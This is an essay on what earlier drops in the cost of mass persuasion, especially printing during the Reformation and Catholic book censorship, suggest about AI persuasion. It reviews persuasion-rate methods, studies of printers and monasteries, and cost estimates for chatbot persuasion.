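# What past shocks to the cost of mass persuasion predict about AI

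## How the cost of persuasion and its political effects are measured

Mass persuasion is the use of messages, rather than force or payment, to change what large numbers of people believe or do. Governments, churches, political parties and advertisers have all practised it. The printing press in fifteenth-century Europe, radio in the 1920s, television after the Second World War, and digital advertising aimed at individuals in this century each made it much cheaper. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may be the next such change, because they can write a political argument for almost nothing and defend it in conversation with many people at once.

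People who worry about AI often assume that earlier falls in the cost of persuasion can help predict who will gain power if AI makes it far cheaper. *Persuasion Tools*, a speculative essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced technology, cites suggestions that printing helped to cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped the totalitarian movements of the early twentieth century. The essay adds that the balance between ideologies might not change if all of them had equally powerful tools, but that in practice some would probably have better tools than others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which tested AI against champion debaters, raises the same concern about election campaigns with access to the most capable systems.

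### Four costs that need not fall together

"Cheaper persuasion" can refer to a fall in any of four costs. The entry cost is what a newcomer must pay, or the permission it must get, before it can address a mass audience. The cost per exposure is the cost of putting one message before one person once the channel exists. The cost of tailoring covers writing different messages for different people and choosing who sees which. The cost per persuaded person is total spending divided by the number of people whose view or vote changed because of it. A medium can greatly reduce any of the first three without much changing the fourth.

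La Ferrera (2016), in *Media as a Tool for Institutional Change in Development*, notes that news has high fixed costs and low marginal costs. A radio station pays almost nothing to reach an extra listener, but it needs a transmitter, a staff and usually a licence. Radio therefore cut the cost per exposure but left the cost of entry high, and governments kept a large say over who could enter.

Almost anyone can buy a digital advert, but buyers bid against each other for the same viewers. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's own price for YouTube adverts that viewers cannot skip as $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views. Campaign practitioners told the researchers that the real average in the 2024 American election season was about $50.

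The clearest saving from AI so far is in writing and tailoring messages. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) modelled the budget of a propagandist who needs a large volume of text. He estimated that a language model would save money once roughly a quarter of its output was usable, and that a highly reliable one would cut the cost of producing content by up to 70%. That figure excludes the cost of getting people to read the content.

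Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading someone with a chatbot, including the cost of finding people to talk to it. Each conversation used about five cents of computing, but recruitment cost much more. They spent $199.74 on adverts on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each with the computing included. They assumed that each conversation raised support for a policy by five percentage points, roughly the effect their survey experiment had found a month after the conversation. At that rate, winning one supporter takes 20 conversations and costs about $74. Offering people a dollar to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, to $48. They estimated that a conventional video advert, at five cents a view, costs $100 per persuaded voter.

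That ranking depends heavily on how much of an advert's effect is assumed to survive in real life. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot keeps its whole effect, but that an advert keeps only 1% of the effect it has when a survey makes people watch it. That was the lowest guess among the twelve experts they consulted. The median guess was 14%, which would put the advert at about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The chatbot is also hard to scale, since only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation on Meta wrote two or more messages.

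More capable models lower the cost per persuaded person by making each conversation more persuasive, but somebody still has to start the conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that conversations with models from 2025 raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. The 2025 study, which used older models, had found the two about equally persuasive.

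### The persuasion rate

Studies of different media report results in different units. The simplest is the percentage-point effect, the difference in a vote share or attitude score between people exposed to a message and comparable people who were not. It is hard to compare across studies because it depends on how many people the message reached and how many of them already agreed with it.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the empirical literature, put the results on a common scale, the persuasion rate. This is the share of people who did not already hold a view, were exposed to a message, and adopted the view because of it. The formula is

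f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

where:

- T is the treatment group, the people or places that the medium reached, and C is the control group, comparable people or places that it reached less or not at all.
- yT and yC are the shares of each group that do what the message urges, such as voting for a party.
- eT and eC are the shares of each group that actually received the message.
- y0 is the share that would have done it with no message, so that 1 − y0 is the share still open to persuasion.

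Suppose that 60% of people listen to a partisan radio station in towns with a clear signal, and 20% do in similar towns behind a ridge. The station's party wins 51% of the vote in the clear towns and 50% in the others. Dividing the 1-point difference in vote share by the 40-point difference in listening gives 0.025. If half of all voters would have backed the party anyway, only the other half could be persuaded, so we divide by one half to get 0.05. This is a persuasion rate of 5%, meaning the station persuaded one in twenty of the listeners who would not otherwise have backed the party.

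Nobody observes y0, because some people listen even in the towns behind the ridge, so DellaVigna and Gentzkow use yC in its place. This makes little difference in the example, where solving for y0 exactly gives a y0 of 49.5% and a persuasion rate of 4.95%. The approximation is less accurate when many people in the control group receive the message and the message works well.

A message can have a high persuasion rate but only a small effect on the result. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of mailed reminders that raise turnout by one percentage point. If only a tenth of the treatment group received one, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. The rate measures how well the reminder worked on people who received it and would not otherwise have voted. For questions about who governs, the one-point rise in turnout is usually more important.

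*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) describes another problem with the formula. When people differ in how they respond, it does not in general estimate the persuasion rate of any actual population. In the radio example, the extra votes come only from the 40% of people whose listening depended on the signal, while 1 − y0 describes everybody. If that 40% contained unusually many unpersuaded people, the formula could give a figure above 100%.

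Jun and Lee derive limits on the persuasion rate without assuming that people are alike. They assume only that exposure never drives anyone away from the view and that reception is as good as random. In the radio example, their limits for the whole population are 2% and 87%. The lower limit is 0.01/0.50, which would be the rate if everyone in the clear towns had listened and no one behind the ridge had. The upper limit is so high because the comparison gives no information about the 20% who listen everywhere or the 40% who do not listen even with a clear signal.

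Published persuasion rates seem best treated as rough estimates. DellaVigna and Gentzkow did not expect the rate to be constant across settings. The estimates they collected for voters range from about 1%, for mailed reminders to vote, to about 20%, for phone calls with the same purpose.

### Separating persuasion from choice

People choose their media, so comparing an outlet's audience with everyone else does not reliably show the outlet's effect. The economists DellaVigna and Kaplan point out that right-wing voters seek out right-wing media, which makes it look as if the media persuaded them. A town may also have more newspapers because it is politically engaged, rather than the reverse. Researchers therefore find or create differences in exposure that the audience did not choose.

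In a randomized field experiment, researchers choose at random who is exposed to a source of persuasion. For *Does the Media Matter?* (2009), Gerber, Karlan and Bergan gave free newspaper subscriptions to randomly chosen households in Virginia before an election, then asked people how they had voted. Some households received a liberal paper and others a conservative one, and both groups were more likely to support the Democrat than households that received neither. Because the households were chosen at random, systematic differences between the groups cannot explain the gap. Such an experiment cannot show how everyone else would react to the same change on a large scale, because a few hundred free subscriptions do not lead a rival party to start its own paper or a government to close one.

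Survey experiments are narrower still, because they pay people to read or discuss the message and so remove the option of ignoring it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared a paid conversation with everyday chatbot use, both on the subject of a universal basic income. A chatbot that people used for their own purposes, and that slipped in arguments when the subject came up naturally, moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers). A single paid conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question, these are shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. 40% of the people assigned to the chatbot with hidden arguments never encountered one.

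In a natural experiment, accident rather than a lottery determines who is exposed. For example, hills may block a radio signal in one valley but not in the next. To isolate the effect of the hills, researchers often calculate how strong each town's signal would be on flat ground, then compare towns with the same calculated signal but different real ones, so that distance from the transmitter does not affect the comparison. Another common method uses differences in when a medium arrives. Cable companies added Fox News, the conservative American news channel, in some towns earlier than in others, so researchers can compare how the vote changed in each group. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) adapts the persuasion rate to before-and-after comparisons of this kind.

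Natural experiments have the advantage of covering real elections, whole populations and sometimes years of exposure. They also tend to find larger effects than experiments on single messages do. One reason, according to *How Campaign Ads Stimulate Political Interest*, is that a single television advert does little by itself, but a voter picks up far more information over a whole campaign than from any one advert.

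Places that got a medium may differ in other ways from places that did not, though. Hills cut towns off from roads and trade as well as from radio, and a cable company may have had commercial reasons for starting where it did. Researchers usually check that the towns voted alike before the medium arrived, which helps but does not rule out such differences. A more basic limit is that comparing places cannot detect an effect the medium had on all of them at once. If radio changed which candidates could win a presidential nomination, it also changed the ballot in towns without a signal, and the comparison would miss that effect.

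Signal strength affects listening but does not measure it, so researchers use it as an instrument, a variable that affects exposure but has no other path to the outcome. They measure how much more people listen, and how much more they vote for the station's party, where the signal is good. They then divide the extra votes by the extra listening, as in the middle term of the persuasion rate. The result applies only to people whose listening depended on the signal, and may not hold for devotees who would have found the station anyway. The data cannot prove that the instrument affects votes only through listening, so researchers have to argue for that in each case.

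### From votes to power

All of these methods measure votes and attitudes, not power shifts, which are lasting changes in who holds office, controls resources or has the right to decide.

Persuasion can change votes without shifting power. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that can pay to change public opinion but needs a majority to carry out a policy. Under that rule, raising support from 30% to 45% achieves nothing, while raising it from 49% to 51% lets the elite act. In the model, an elite that is unsure which policy it will want next year does best to keep the public near an even split, where a small change in opinion is enough to create a majority for either side, so cheaper persuasion might lead to close divisions rather than landslides. When two opposed elites alternate in office, an even split also makes it easy for the rival to win a majority, so each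 has some reason to move opinion far enough that the other would struggle to do so.

Power can also shift without a change in votes. Politicians respond to voters they expect to be paying attention, even if none have switched sides yet. In the United States in the 1930s, counties where more households owned radios received more unemployment relief, which changed who got public money without a change of president. Some rulers also take office by appointment, as Hitler did when he became chancellor and gained control of German radio.

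To understand a new medium, we need to consider four questions besides how much it affects votes.

1. Who could use the cheaper channel? This is mostly a matter of entry cost, including permission.
2. Could rivals answer on it? A one-sided channel is a medium that one political side can use and its rivals cannot. In a two-sided contest rival sides can use the same medium on similar terms, and much of what each gains the other may take back. In Germany, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, found that radio slowed the growth of the Nazi vote while the Weimar government controlled its political news, and helped the Nazis once they controlled it.
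3. Could rulers close it? A channel that a government can license, censor or switch off is a poor tool for the government's opponents, however cheap it is.
4. What changed, and for how long? Most persuasive effects decay, meaning that they shrink in the weeks or months after exposure. In the chatbot experiment that Chen and colleagues began in December 2024, support for immigrants' access to college aid rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and five weeks later 0.21 points of that remained.

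Persuasion that fades quickly can still do harm, because elections take place on a fixed day. A message that works for a week can decide who holds office for years if it arrives in the week before the vote, and the winner may then be able to change the rules on licences and censorship.

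## The printing press and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg developed printing with movable metal type in the German city of Mainz around 1450. In October 1517 Martin Luther, a theologian at Wittenberg in Saxony, circulated ninety-five theses against abuses in the Catholic Church, above all the sale of indulgences, which promised buyers an early release from purgatory. By 1555 much of Germany was Protestant, and its rulers had taken over much of the Church's wealth. Historians have long argued about how much the press contributed to these changes, and since about 2010 economists have tried to find out by comparing cities.

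The Reformation is probably the strongest candidate for a case where cheaper persuasion shifted power as well as opinion. However, most of the power went to territorial lords, who had not made the arguments in the pamphlets.

### Cheap books and open entry

A scribe's hundredth copy of a book took as much work as the first, but a printer could set the type once and print hundreds of copies. Dittmar and Seabold's draft study of European printing up to 1600, *New Media and Market Structure* (2017), describes a press that paid 3 florins in the 1480s to set 20 pages of Plato's dialogues in type and printed almost 1,000 copies from them. A good scribe charged 1 florin to copy 20 pages once, so the typesetting cost as much as three handwritten copies, though paper and presswork were extra.

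In a research summary for the London School of Economics, the two economists estimate that book prices fell by 2.4% a year for over a century after Gutenberg. Part of that fall reflects changes in the content and appearance of books. Prices for books of the same kind fell by 1.7% a year, so such a book cost less than a fifth as much after a hundred years.

Local competition sped up the fall in book prices. When one more printer set up in a city, prices there fell by 25% within a decade, according to Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019). At the general rate of 1.7% a year, the same fall would have taken about 17 years.

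Starting a printing business was expensive, but printers did not need permission. In the mid-1500s a full set of equipment cost as much as a skilled worker earned in 4 to 10 years, so most printers needed wealth or a rich backer. Craft guild rules did not cover printing, and governments and the Church left the trade alone into the sixteenth century. Some cities restricted religious printing once Protestant texts began to appear, but Rome did not issue its Index of Forbidden Books until 1559. The Ottoman Empire, by contrast, had no press printing in Turkish until the 1720s.

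Printing firms were small and spread over many cities. A firm with one press usually employed one or two typesetters and two pressmen. In 1500, 42% of the 83 European cities with printing had only one firm, and 24% had five or more. By 1550, 150 cities had printing. Books were heavy to cart and water ruined them, so printers usually reprinted a text from another city instead of importing it. A ruler who wanted to stop a text therefore had to deal with dozens of shops, most of them in other rulers' territory.

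### The decades before Luther

Nearly seventy years passed between Gutenberg's invention and Luther's theses. For most of that time, printing seems to have helped the Church more than its critics. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, notes that the Church was one of printers' biggest early customers. It had them print indulgences, papal decrees and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press, and printers had produced nearly eight million books, most of them religious and in Latin.

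Several things held back any political effect. Printers had to learn how to make the business pay. The historian Andrew Pettegree writes in *Print and the Reformation* that the scholars who first welcomed printing knew they wanted more and cheaper books, but knew much less about how the industry could support itself. The method of casting type also stayed partly secret until about 1540, which slowed new entrants.

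Latin was a further barrier because it limited the audience to the educated. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran's *Language, Knowledge, and Growth* dates the switch from Latin to spoken languages to the years immediately after 1517. The timing suggests that the religious quarrel was at least as much a cause of the mass audience for print as a result of it. Demand then grew very quickly. Luther's 30 publications between 1517 and 1520 sold more than 300,000 copies.

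By 1500, the price of printed material had been falling for decades, but printing had shown few political effects that threatened the Church. Small early effects of a medium, including AI, are therefore weak evidence about its later effects.

### Printers' deaths and Protestant cities

Luther's arguments spread most in cities where printers competed. City councils at first opposed reform, so a printer with a council contract took a risk by publishing Luther. The printers known to hold such contracts were not among the early supporters of reform. Printers without contracts had less to lose and needed something to sell. In Basel, Adam Petri cornered the local market in Lutheran works. In Strasbourg, all five large firms printed Protestant texts, including one owned by a committed Catholic. Johan Knappe of Erfurt published both Luther and the papal bull that condemned him. Catholics also used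 the same presses to oppose the Reformation.

A lively city might both attract printers and welcome new ideas, so a simple comparison of cities could be misleading. In *New media and competition*, the public version of their study, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) avoided this problem by using printers' deaths as a natural experiment.

When a master printer died, his firm weakened because few people had his mix of technical skill, languages and contacts. His death also broke up agreements among local printers to limit competition. In 1480 the two largest printers in Venice formed a syndicate, but both men died within a year and it dissolved. Dittmar, in *New media, competition and growth*, followed more than 7,000 firms and found that an owner's early death greatly reduced his firm's output, but new printers moved in and competition in the city increased for a long time afterwards.

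Printers' deaths between 1508 and 1517 were not caused by their neighbours' later conversion to Protestantism, so they can serve as an instrument for the level of competition among a city's printers when Luther's theses appeared. In the 2017 draft, Dittmar and Seabold applied this approach to 191 German-speaking cities. They sorted religious works into Protestant and Catholic by the wording of their long titles, with a statistical method that classified writers of known faith correctly 86% of the time.

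Each extra printing firm a city had before the Reformation led to about 134 more Protestant publications and about 56 more Catholic ones between 1518 and 1554, though both estimates have wide margins of error. In simpler comparisons that don't use an instrumental variable, cities with several printers produced far more Protestant works than cities with one, and hardly any more Catholic works. Dittmar and Seabold acknowledge that they cannot rule out an equal effect on both sides. The evidence that competition produced more religious argument is therefore stronger than the evidence that it favoured the Protestants.

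The instrument also has a weakness. Dittmar and Seabold counted every firm active at any point in the ten years, so when a printer died and a newcomer replaced him, the count could rise even if the number of shops open at any one time did not.

From the 1520s, many German cities passed Reformation laws, which changed church services, set up public schools and expanded welfare. Dittmar and Seabold compared cities by how many Protestant works their printers produced from 1518 to 1521, the first years of the controversy. A city with output one standard deviation higher was six to nine percentage points more likely to pass such a law by 1554. The gap was similar between cities in the same 70-kilometre square, which had much the same regional influences.

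The timing is also consistent with printing having influenced the laws. Before 1517, cities that later passed laws printed much the same religious material as other cities. Their Protestant share of religious printing then rose in the years before the law and levelled off afterwards. The six-to-nine-point figure is a correlation, but Dittmar and Seabold report that differences in Protestant printing caused by printers' deaths also changed a city's chance of passing a law.

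Dittmar and Seabold (2015) found in *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* that competition among printers mattered most, for both pamphlets and laws, where city governments had the least legal independence from feudal lords. An open press may have partly made up for a lack of political rights. It was not enough alone, though, and Cologne stayed Catholic despite being one of the main German printing centres. Dittmar and Meisenzahl (2018) found in *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth* that cities adopted the laws where the new religious competition interacted with local politics.

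### Did having a press make a city Protestant?

Rubin (2014), in the published version of *Printing and Protestants*, estimated that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

Before any adjustment, European cities with a press were if anything less likely to adopt the Reformation. Printers preferred large cities, and cities with bishops and universities, where the Church was often strong. In the 2012 working paper, Rubin adjusted for these differences, for region, and for distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement. After these adjustments, cities with a press were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11.0 points more likely in 1600. In 1530 there was no statistically significant difference.

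Adjustments like these cannot account for unmeasured factors, such as how many people could read before printing arrived. Rubin therefore used a city's distance from Mainz as an instrument for having a press. The earliest printers were Gutenberg's apprentices and business partners, who kept secret the alloys used to cast type, and printing spread outward from Mainz as they moved.

With the instrument, the estimates were much larger, at 52.1 points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. Rubin argues that the simple comparison greatly understates the effect because the Church bought so much early printing that presses went to places where it had influence. He attributes the decline over the century to the spread of presses to more cities, to politics and to the Catholic Counter-Reformation.

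When adding an instrument raises an estimate this much, the instrument needs a close look. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, argues, first on historical grounds, that distance from Mainz and distance from Wittenberg are both unreliable instruments. Luther's writings had appeared in print as far away as Basel by the end of 1517, and his works usually crossed the Empire within a year. Among pamphlets printed in several cities, editions from more than 400 kilometres away from Wittenberg came out on average only about a month later than nearer ones. Printing had also spread to more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries by 1480, and Zhao sees no reason why distance from Mainz should still have limited access to a press in 1500.

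The second part is statistical. An instrument has to pass a first stage, meaning it must predict the thing it stands in for. Zhao took an existing analysis in which distance from Wittenberg predicted whether a German city was Protestant by 1600, and replaced Wittenberg with 25 other places in turn. Distance from 24 of them also predicted Protestantism. Cities closer to Rome or Vienna appeared more likely to be Protestant, although Rome was the seat of the papacy and Vienna the seat of the Catholic Habsburgs. On a common scale, the apparent effect of distance from Rome was more than three times that of distance from Wittenberg.

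Zhao's explanation is that neighbouring places resemble each other. Anything that varies smoothly across a map, such as language or political ties, will correlate to some extent with distance from almost any point. Zhao tested this by simulating countries in which an outcome depended only on distance from one random point, then checking whether distance from a different random point seemed to matter. The second distance was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in 94% of trials.

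This weakens Rubin's estimate but doesn't quite refute it. Zhao ran the tests with other cities on studies that used Wittenberg, and relied on the simulations and the history of early printing to extend the objection to Mainz. Rubin had also adjusted for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, which should remove some of the geographical patterns that Zhao describes, but the simulations suggest that such adjustments work well only when the researcher has picked the true centre. Before Zhao's paper appeared, Rubin and several colleagues had begun studying networks, including Luther's own, to explain where the Reformation spread.

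The figures of 29 and 52 points therefore seem too uncertain to measure the power of print. The 9-to-11-point gap is more believable in size, but unmeasured differences between cities could explain it. The evidence from printers' deaths holds up best against Zhao's criticism because it does not depend on distance from Mainz.

Zhao's facts about speed could also be evidence that printing mattered. Luther's ideas could cross the Empire within a year partly because presses were already there to reprint them, and printers in 63 European cities produced his work between 1517 and 1530. Comparisons between cities would miss most of an effect that widespread.

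### Sermons, conversation and neighbouring princes

Most Germans could not read. The historian Robert Scribner argued that Reformation ideas spread mainly by word of mouth, through conversation, preaching and people reading aloud in public. This is a serious objection to accounts in which pamphlets converted readers one by one.

Much of the evidence suggests that print and talk worked in sequence. Pamphlets were typically about eight pages long, and their authors wrote them to be read aloud. The pamphlets first reached clergy and educated townspeople, who spread the message in sermons and meetings. In Zürich, activism began when a printer and his workers broke the Lenten fast in front of Zwingli. After the city arrested them, Zwingli preached in their defence, and a pamphlet of the sermon opened a public debate.

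It is hard to tell whether preachers would have succeeded without print. Jan Hus, a Bohemian reformer with complaints similar to Luther's, died at the stake in 1415, before Gutenberg developed his press. But Luther had other advantages that Hus lacked, including the Ottoman advance into central Europe, which pushed both the Pope and Emperor Charles V to make concessions to the reformers. Hus's failure alone therefore cannot separate the effect of print from the effects of these other advantages.

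A different account gives the main role to princes. In a 2012 article, Davide Cantoni argued that a ruler was more likely to become Protestant if his neighbours already had, because they could offer a military alliance against the Emperor and a model for reform. Saxony was one of the first territories to convert, so on this view it influenced its neighbours, who influenced theirs. Zhao doubts this evidence because distance from Saxony is open to the same statistical objection. Prussia and Hesse converted about as early, and the part of Saxony that turned Protestant was entangled with another part under a firmly Catholic duke.

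The idea that princes looked to their neighbours remains plausible without that evidence, because Protestant princes did form a military alliance in 1530. It also fits Rubin's study, in which the estimated effect of an early press shrank as the century went on and rulers settled more of the religious questions. The city data can't be used to calculate a persuasion rate, because they record each place's official religion, which a council or prince could decide against the wishes of many residents.

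### How the lords gained

Before the Reformation, the Church controlled about a third of the farmland in the principality of Württemberg and about a quarter in the lordship of Ruppin. Rulers relied on the Church to make their authority look legitimate, and in return gave it land, tax exemptions and a share of political power. The two sides had fought over these terms for centuries. In *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2017) treat this exchange as a market and the Reformation as the arrival of a competitor. Once a second church could also legitimize rulers, they could get that support by giving up less in return.

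Pamphlets and sermons first made the Church's wealth unpopular. Reformers taught that people could reach salvation through faith without paying for an elaborate priesthood, and that monasteries had no right to their riches. A popular declaration from the 1520s complained that "everywhere there are too many monasteries". The reformers also needed the protection of princes, which put the princes in a strong position. Protestant theologians wrote detailed legal opinions that used the Church's own law and Roman law to justify lords taking over Church property.

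Lords began to seize monasteries in the 1520s, and the Church sued them in the Empire's highest court. After a purge of Protestant jurists from that court, Protestant princes formed a military alliance, the Schmalkaldic League, in 1530. One of its main aims was to keep the seized property, and its official position paper of 1540 discussed property before religious doctrine. The League went to war with the Emperor in 1546, and the settlement that followed in effect legalised the earlier seizures. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg established that, with some exceptions, a territory's ruler would decide its religion. This was a power shift because the lords had gained both resources and the right to decide their territories' religion.

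Cantoni and colleagues measured the transfer of wealth with records of 3,094 monasteries, counting how many were open within 25 kilometres of each of more than 2,200 German towns. Until 1517 the numbers were steady in all regions. By 1600 they had fallen by more than two-thirds around towns whose lords became Protestant. Monasteries also closed in Catholic territories, though the transfer there was smaller.

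After the Reformation began, graduates of Protestant universities increasingly became officials, city councillors and other secular professionals instead of priests and monks, and students turned from theology towards law and the arts. Graduates had already been moving away from Church careers before 1517, but no faster at universities that later became Protestant than at others. In construction records for over 2,000 towns, new projects shifted from churches towards secular buildings almost exactly when the Reformation began. The growth was mainly in palaces and administrative buildings.

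Cantoni and colleagues tested several other explanations for the building boom. If Protestant lords had just taken over the Church's charitable work, there would have been more hospitals and schools, but these did not increase in the same way. Military building did not increase either, so religious war does not explain the boom. The pattern also held in small towns, and in territories that became Protestant because an unexpected ruler inherited them. These tests support the link between the Reformation and the lords' gains, but the link between printing and the Reformation is less certain, and the tests do not show how much of the Reformation was due to printing.

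Other groups that hoped to benefit got much less. Peasants rose across most of Germany between 1524 and 1526. Luther rejected their grievances but urged the lords to seek a peaceful solution, and the lords crushed the revolt. Unlike preachers and printers, the lords had the soldiers, courts and officials they needed to gain property from a change in opinion. The historian R. H. Tawney wrote in 1926 that the Reformation's political and economic consequences came "without design, and against the intention of most reformers".

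A lord could gain from the Reformation without changing his religion, because competition from Protestants made the Catholic Church's blessing less valuable and gave Catholic rulers more room to bargain. Cantoni and colleagues found that building in Catholic areas near a Protestant border resembled the Protestant pattern more than building in Catholic areas further away did.

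## Printing where rulers or the Church restricted it

In Germany, a banned author could usually find a printer in the next lord's territory. Catholic rulers elsewhere governed larger areas, and from the 1540s they and the Church published lists of forbidden books to try to keep dissenting authors out of print. In the Ottoman Empire, which ruled the Balkans, Anatolia and much of the Arab world, Muslims printed nothing in Turkish for almost three centuries after Gutenberg. These places can be contrasted with Germany because the press was the same machine in all of them. The evidence is much better for the Catholic lists than for the Ottomans.

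### How the indexes worked

Popes had issued orders against heretical printing since 1479, and Emperor Charles V banned Luther's works in 1521. Most of these orders dealt with particular authors or cities. According to *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021), the University of Paris published the first formal index, a systematic list of forbidden authors and works, in 1544. Louvain, Venice and the Spanish Inquisition soon issued their own.

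Rome's first index, in 1559, condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half of them contained nothing against religion, and the Church banned them only because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers protested, and a papal commission produced a revised list in 1564. It had three parts: heretics whose past and future writings were all forbidden, particular books by authors who were still Catholics, and anonymous works. From 1571 a permanent office in Rome, the Congregation of the Index, kept the list up to date, according to The New York Review of Books.

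Rome considered its index binding on all Catholics but relied on governments to enforce it. Portugal, Bavaria and the lands that are now Belgium adopted the 1564 rules by royal edict. France and most of Germany did not accept them, and Spain used its own Inquisition's list. In Venice, officials inspected books at the customs house and in shops, fined the owners of banned ones and burned the books. Printers who obeyed could do well, such as Christophe Plantin of Antwerp, who had a licence and published more than forty editions of one approved prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*.

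### How far printers complied

Becker and colleagues matched 2,118 authors from the sixteenth-century indexes of forbidden books to a catalogue of 709,986 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. These authors accounted for 13.5% of the editions. The researchers treated everything by a listed author as banned, although the Church had condemned the complete works of only about two-thirds of the listed authors.

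Readers lose interest in most authors eventually, so a fall in the printing of forbidden authors does not by itself show that censorship worked. Becker and colleagues therefore compared the printing of forbidden authors with that of other authors, before and after each index, in cities within 500 kilometres of the place that issued it. Printing of the two groups had followed similar trends before most of the indexes. The table gives the chance that a city printed a given forbidden author at least once in a decade, and how much that chance fell, relative to other authors, over the following three decades.

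| Index | Chance before | Change, all cities nearby | Change, cities in the same jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3% | −1.5 points | −2.1 points |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6% | −1.3 points | −2.5 points |
| Venice, 1549 | 1.9% | −1.4 points | −3.0 points |
| Rome, 1559 | 0.5% | −0.5 points | −0.4 points |
| Parma, 1580 | 1.1% | −0.6 points | −0.7 points |
| Munich, 1582 | 1.3% | −0.3 points (not significant) | −1.2 points |

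The Paris index cut the chance by about two-thirds. The estimated effect on the number of editions is also negative but less precise. Most indexes had more effect in the territory of the authority behind them, though several also had some effect outside it. Compliance was generally stronger in areas where many towns were named after saints, which suggests that some printers obeyed out of conviction.

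The Spanish and Portuguese indexes of banned books made little measurable difference. In Spain this was probably because there was little left to suppress. The Inquisition had been pursuing heretics since 1478, and Spanish printers published at most one of the ten leading Protestant authors in any five-year period.

The early indexes reduced the printing of Protestant and Catholic authors about equally. The indexes of Rome and Parma reduced only the printing of non-Protestants, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign that the Church was containing dissent in its own ranks. But printers near Rome had already almost stopped publishing the listed Protestants, so the index could hardly have reduced the printing of their work further.

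Some of the banned printing moved elsewhere. Historians describe the trade shifting from Paris to Holland, and to Lyon and other provincial towns where the Paris theologians could not enforce their rules. After 1564, Luther's works were published on average about 75 kilometres further north. Oxford librarians used the Index, the Church's list of banned books, as a guide to which Protestant books to buy.

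### The cost to scholarship

Censorship affected publishers as well as authors. After every index in the table except the Paris one, publishers who had printed forbidden authors became about two to three percentage points less likely than others to publish anything at all.

Becker and colleagues also looked at where 3,670 notable people from the German-speaking lands were born and died. Among cities with similar total output, those that printed more forbidden books tended to attract more of these people. In separate comparisons, the link appeared in Catholic cities but not in Protestant ones. It may not be causal, because a tolerant city might attract both banned books and notable people. They also report that defiant cities grew faster, but their printed formula for defiance subtracts the later share of forbidden books from the earlier one. Taken literally, that would reverse the result,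 so it seems best to set the growth finding aside.

*Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) covers 2,944 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities or academies between 1400 and 1750. It counts each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, including posthumous editions, and records whether the Church banned any of them.

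In the observed data, the median Italian scholar of 1470–1539 had 93 publications, compared with 53 in Europe as a whole. By 1680–1749 the Italian median had fallen to 27, while the European one was 51. The share of Italian scholars with a banned work fell from 11% to 5% between the two periods. The banned scholars were the most prominent, with a median of roughly 1,200 publications in the earlier period and about 170 in the later one.

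Nobody recorded how many scholars held non-conformist ideas, so Blasutto and de la Croix inferred this from a model. In the model, each generation reads the books that are available, builds on the best of them and writes new ones, and printers choose between conformist and non-conformist work. The Church removes a fixed fraction of the non-conformist books. If r is the ratio of non-conformist to conformist authors and c is the rate of censorship, then

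r in the next generation = (1 − c) × r²

The ratio is squared because a larger share of non-conformist books makes such books easier to find and also reflects better books for the next generation to build on.

In the model, if there is no censorship, non-conformists take over when their starting share is above 50% and die out when it is below. The estimated censorship rate, c, is 18%, which raises this threshold to 55%. The estimated non-conformist share in 1470–1539 is 52%, between the two thresholds. In the simulation, that share falls to 29% by 1680–1749 with censorship and rises to 62% without it. An earlier working paper with the same title (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2022) gave a censorship rate of 19% and a fall in the share from 51% to 24%.

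The result therefore depends heavily on the starting share. If that share had been 60%, the same censorship would have failed, and if it had been 45%, the Church would not have needed any. Without knowing how close other cases are to a tipping point, we cannot apply to them an estimate of how little censorship is enough.

Blasutto and de la Croix also conclude from a simulation that average log publications per scholar would have been 43% higher in 1680–1749 without censorship, with a range of 27% to 59% under different assumptions. The working paper had put the loss at 34%. These percentages apply to the logarithm of publications, so they understate the change in the actual number. When they apply the 43% to the real data, a typical scholar's total rises from about 30 to about 130. About half of the simulated loss comes from talented people moving into safe subjects. Michelangelo Ricci,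 a capable Roman mathematician who gave up mathematics for Church law, might be a real example.

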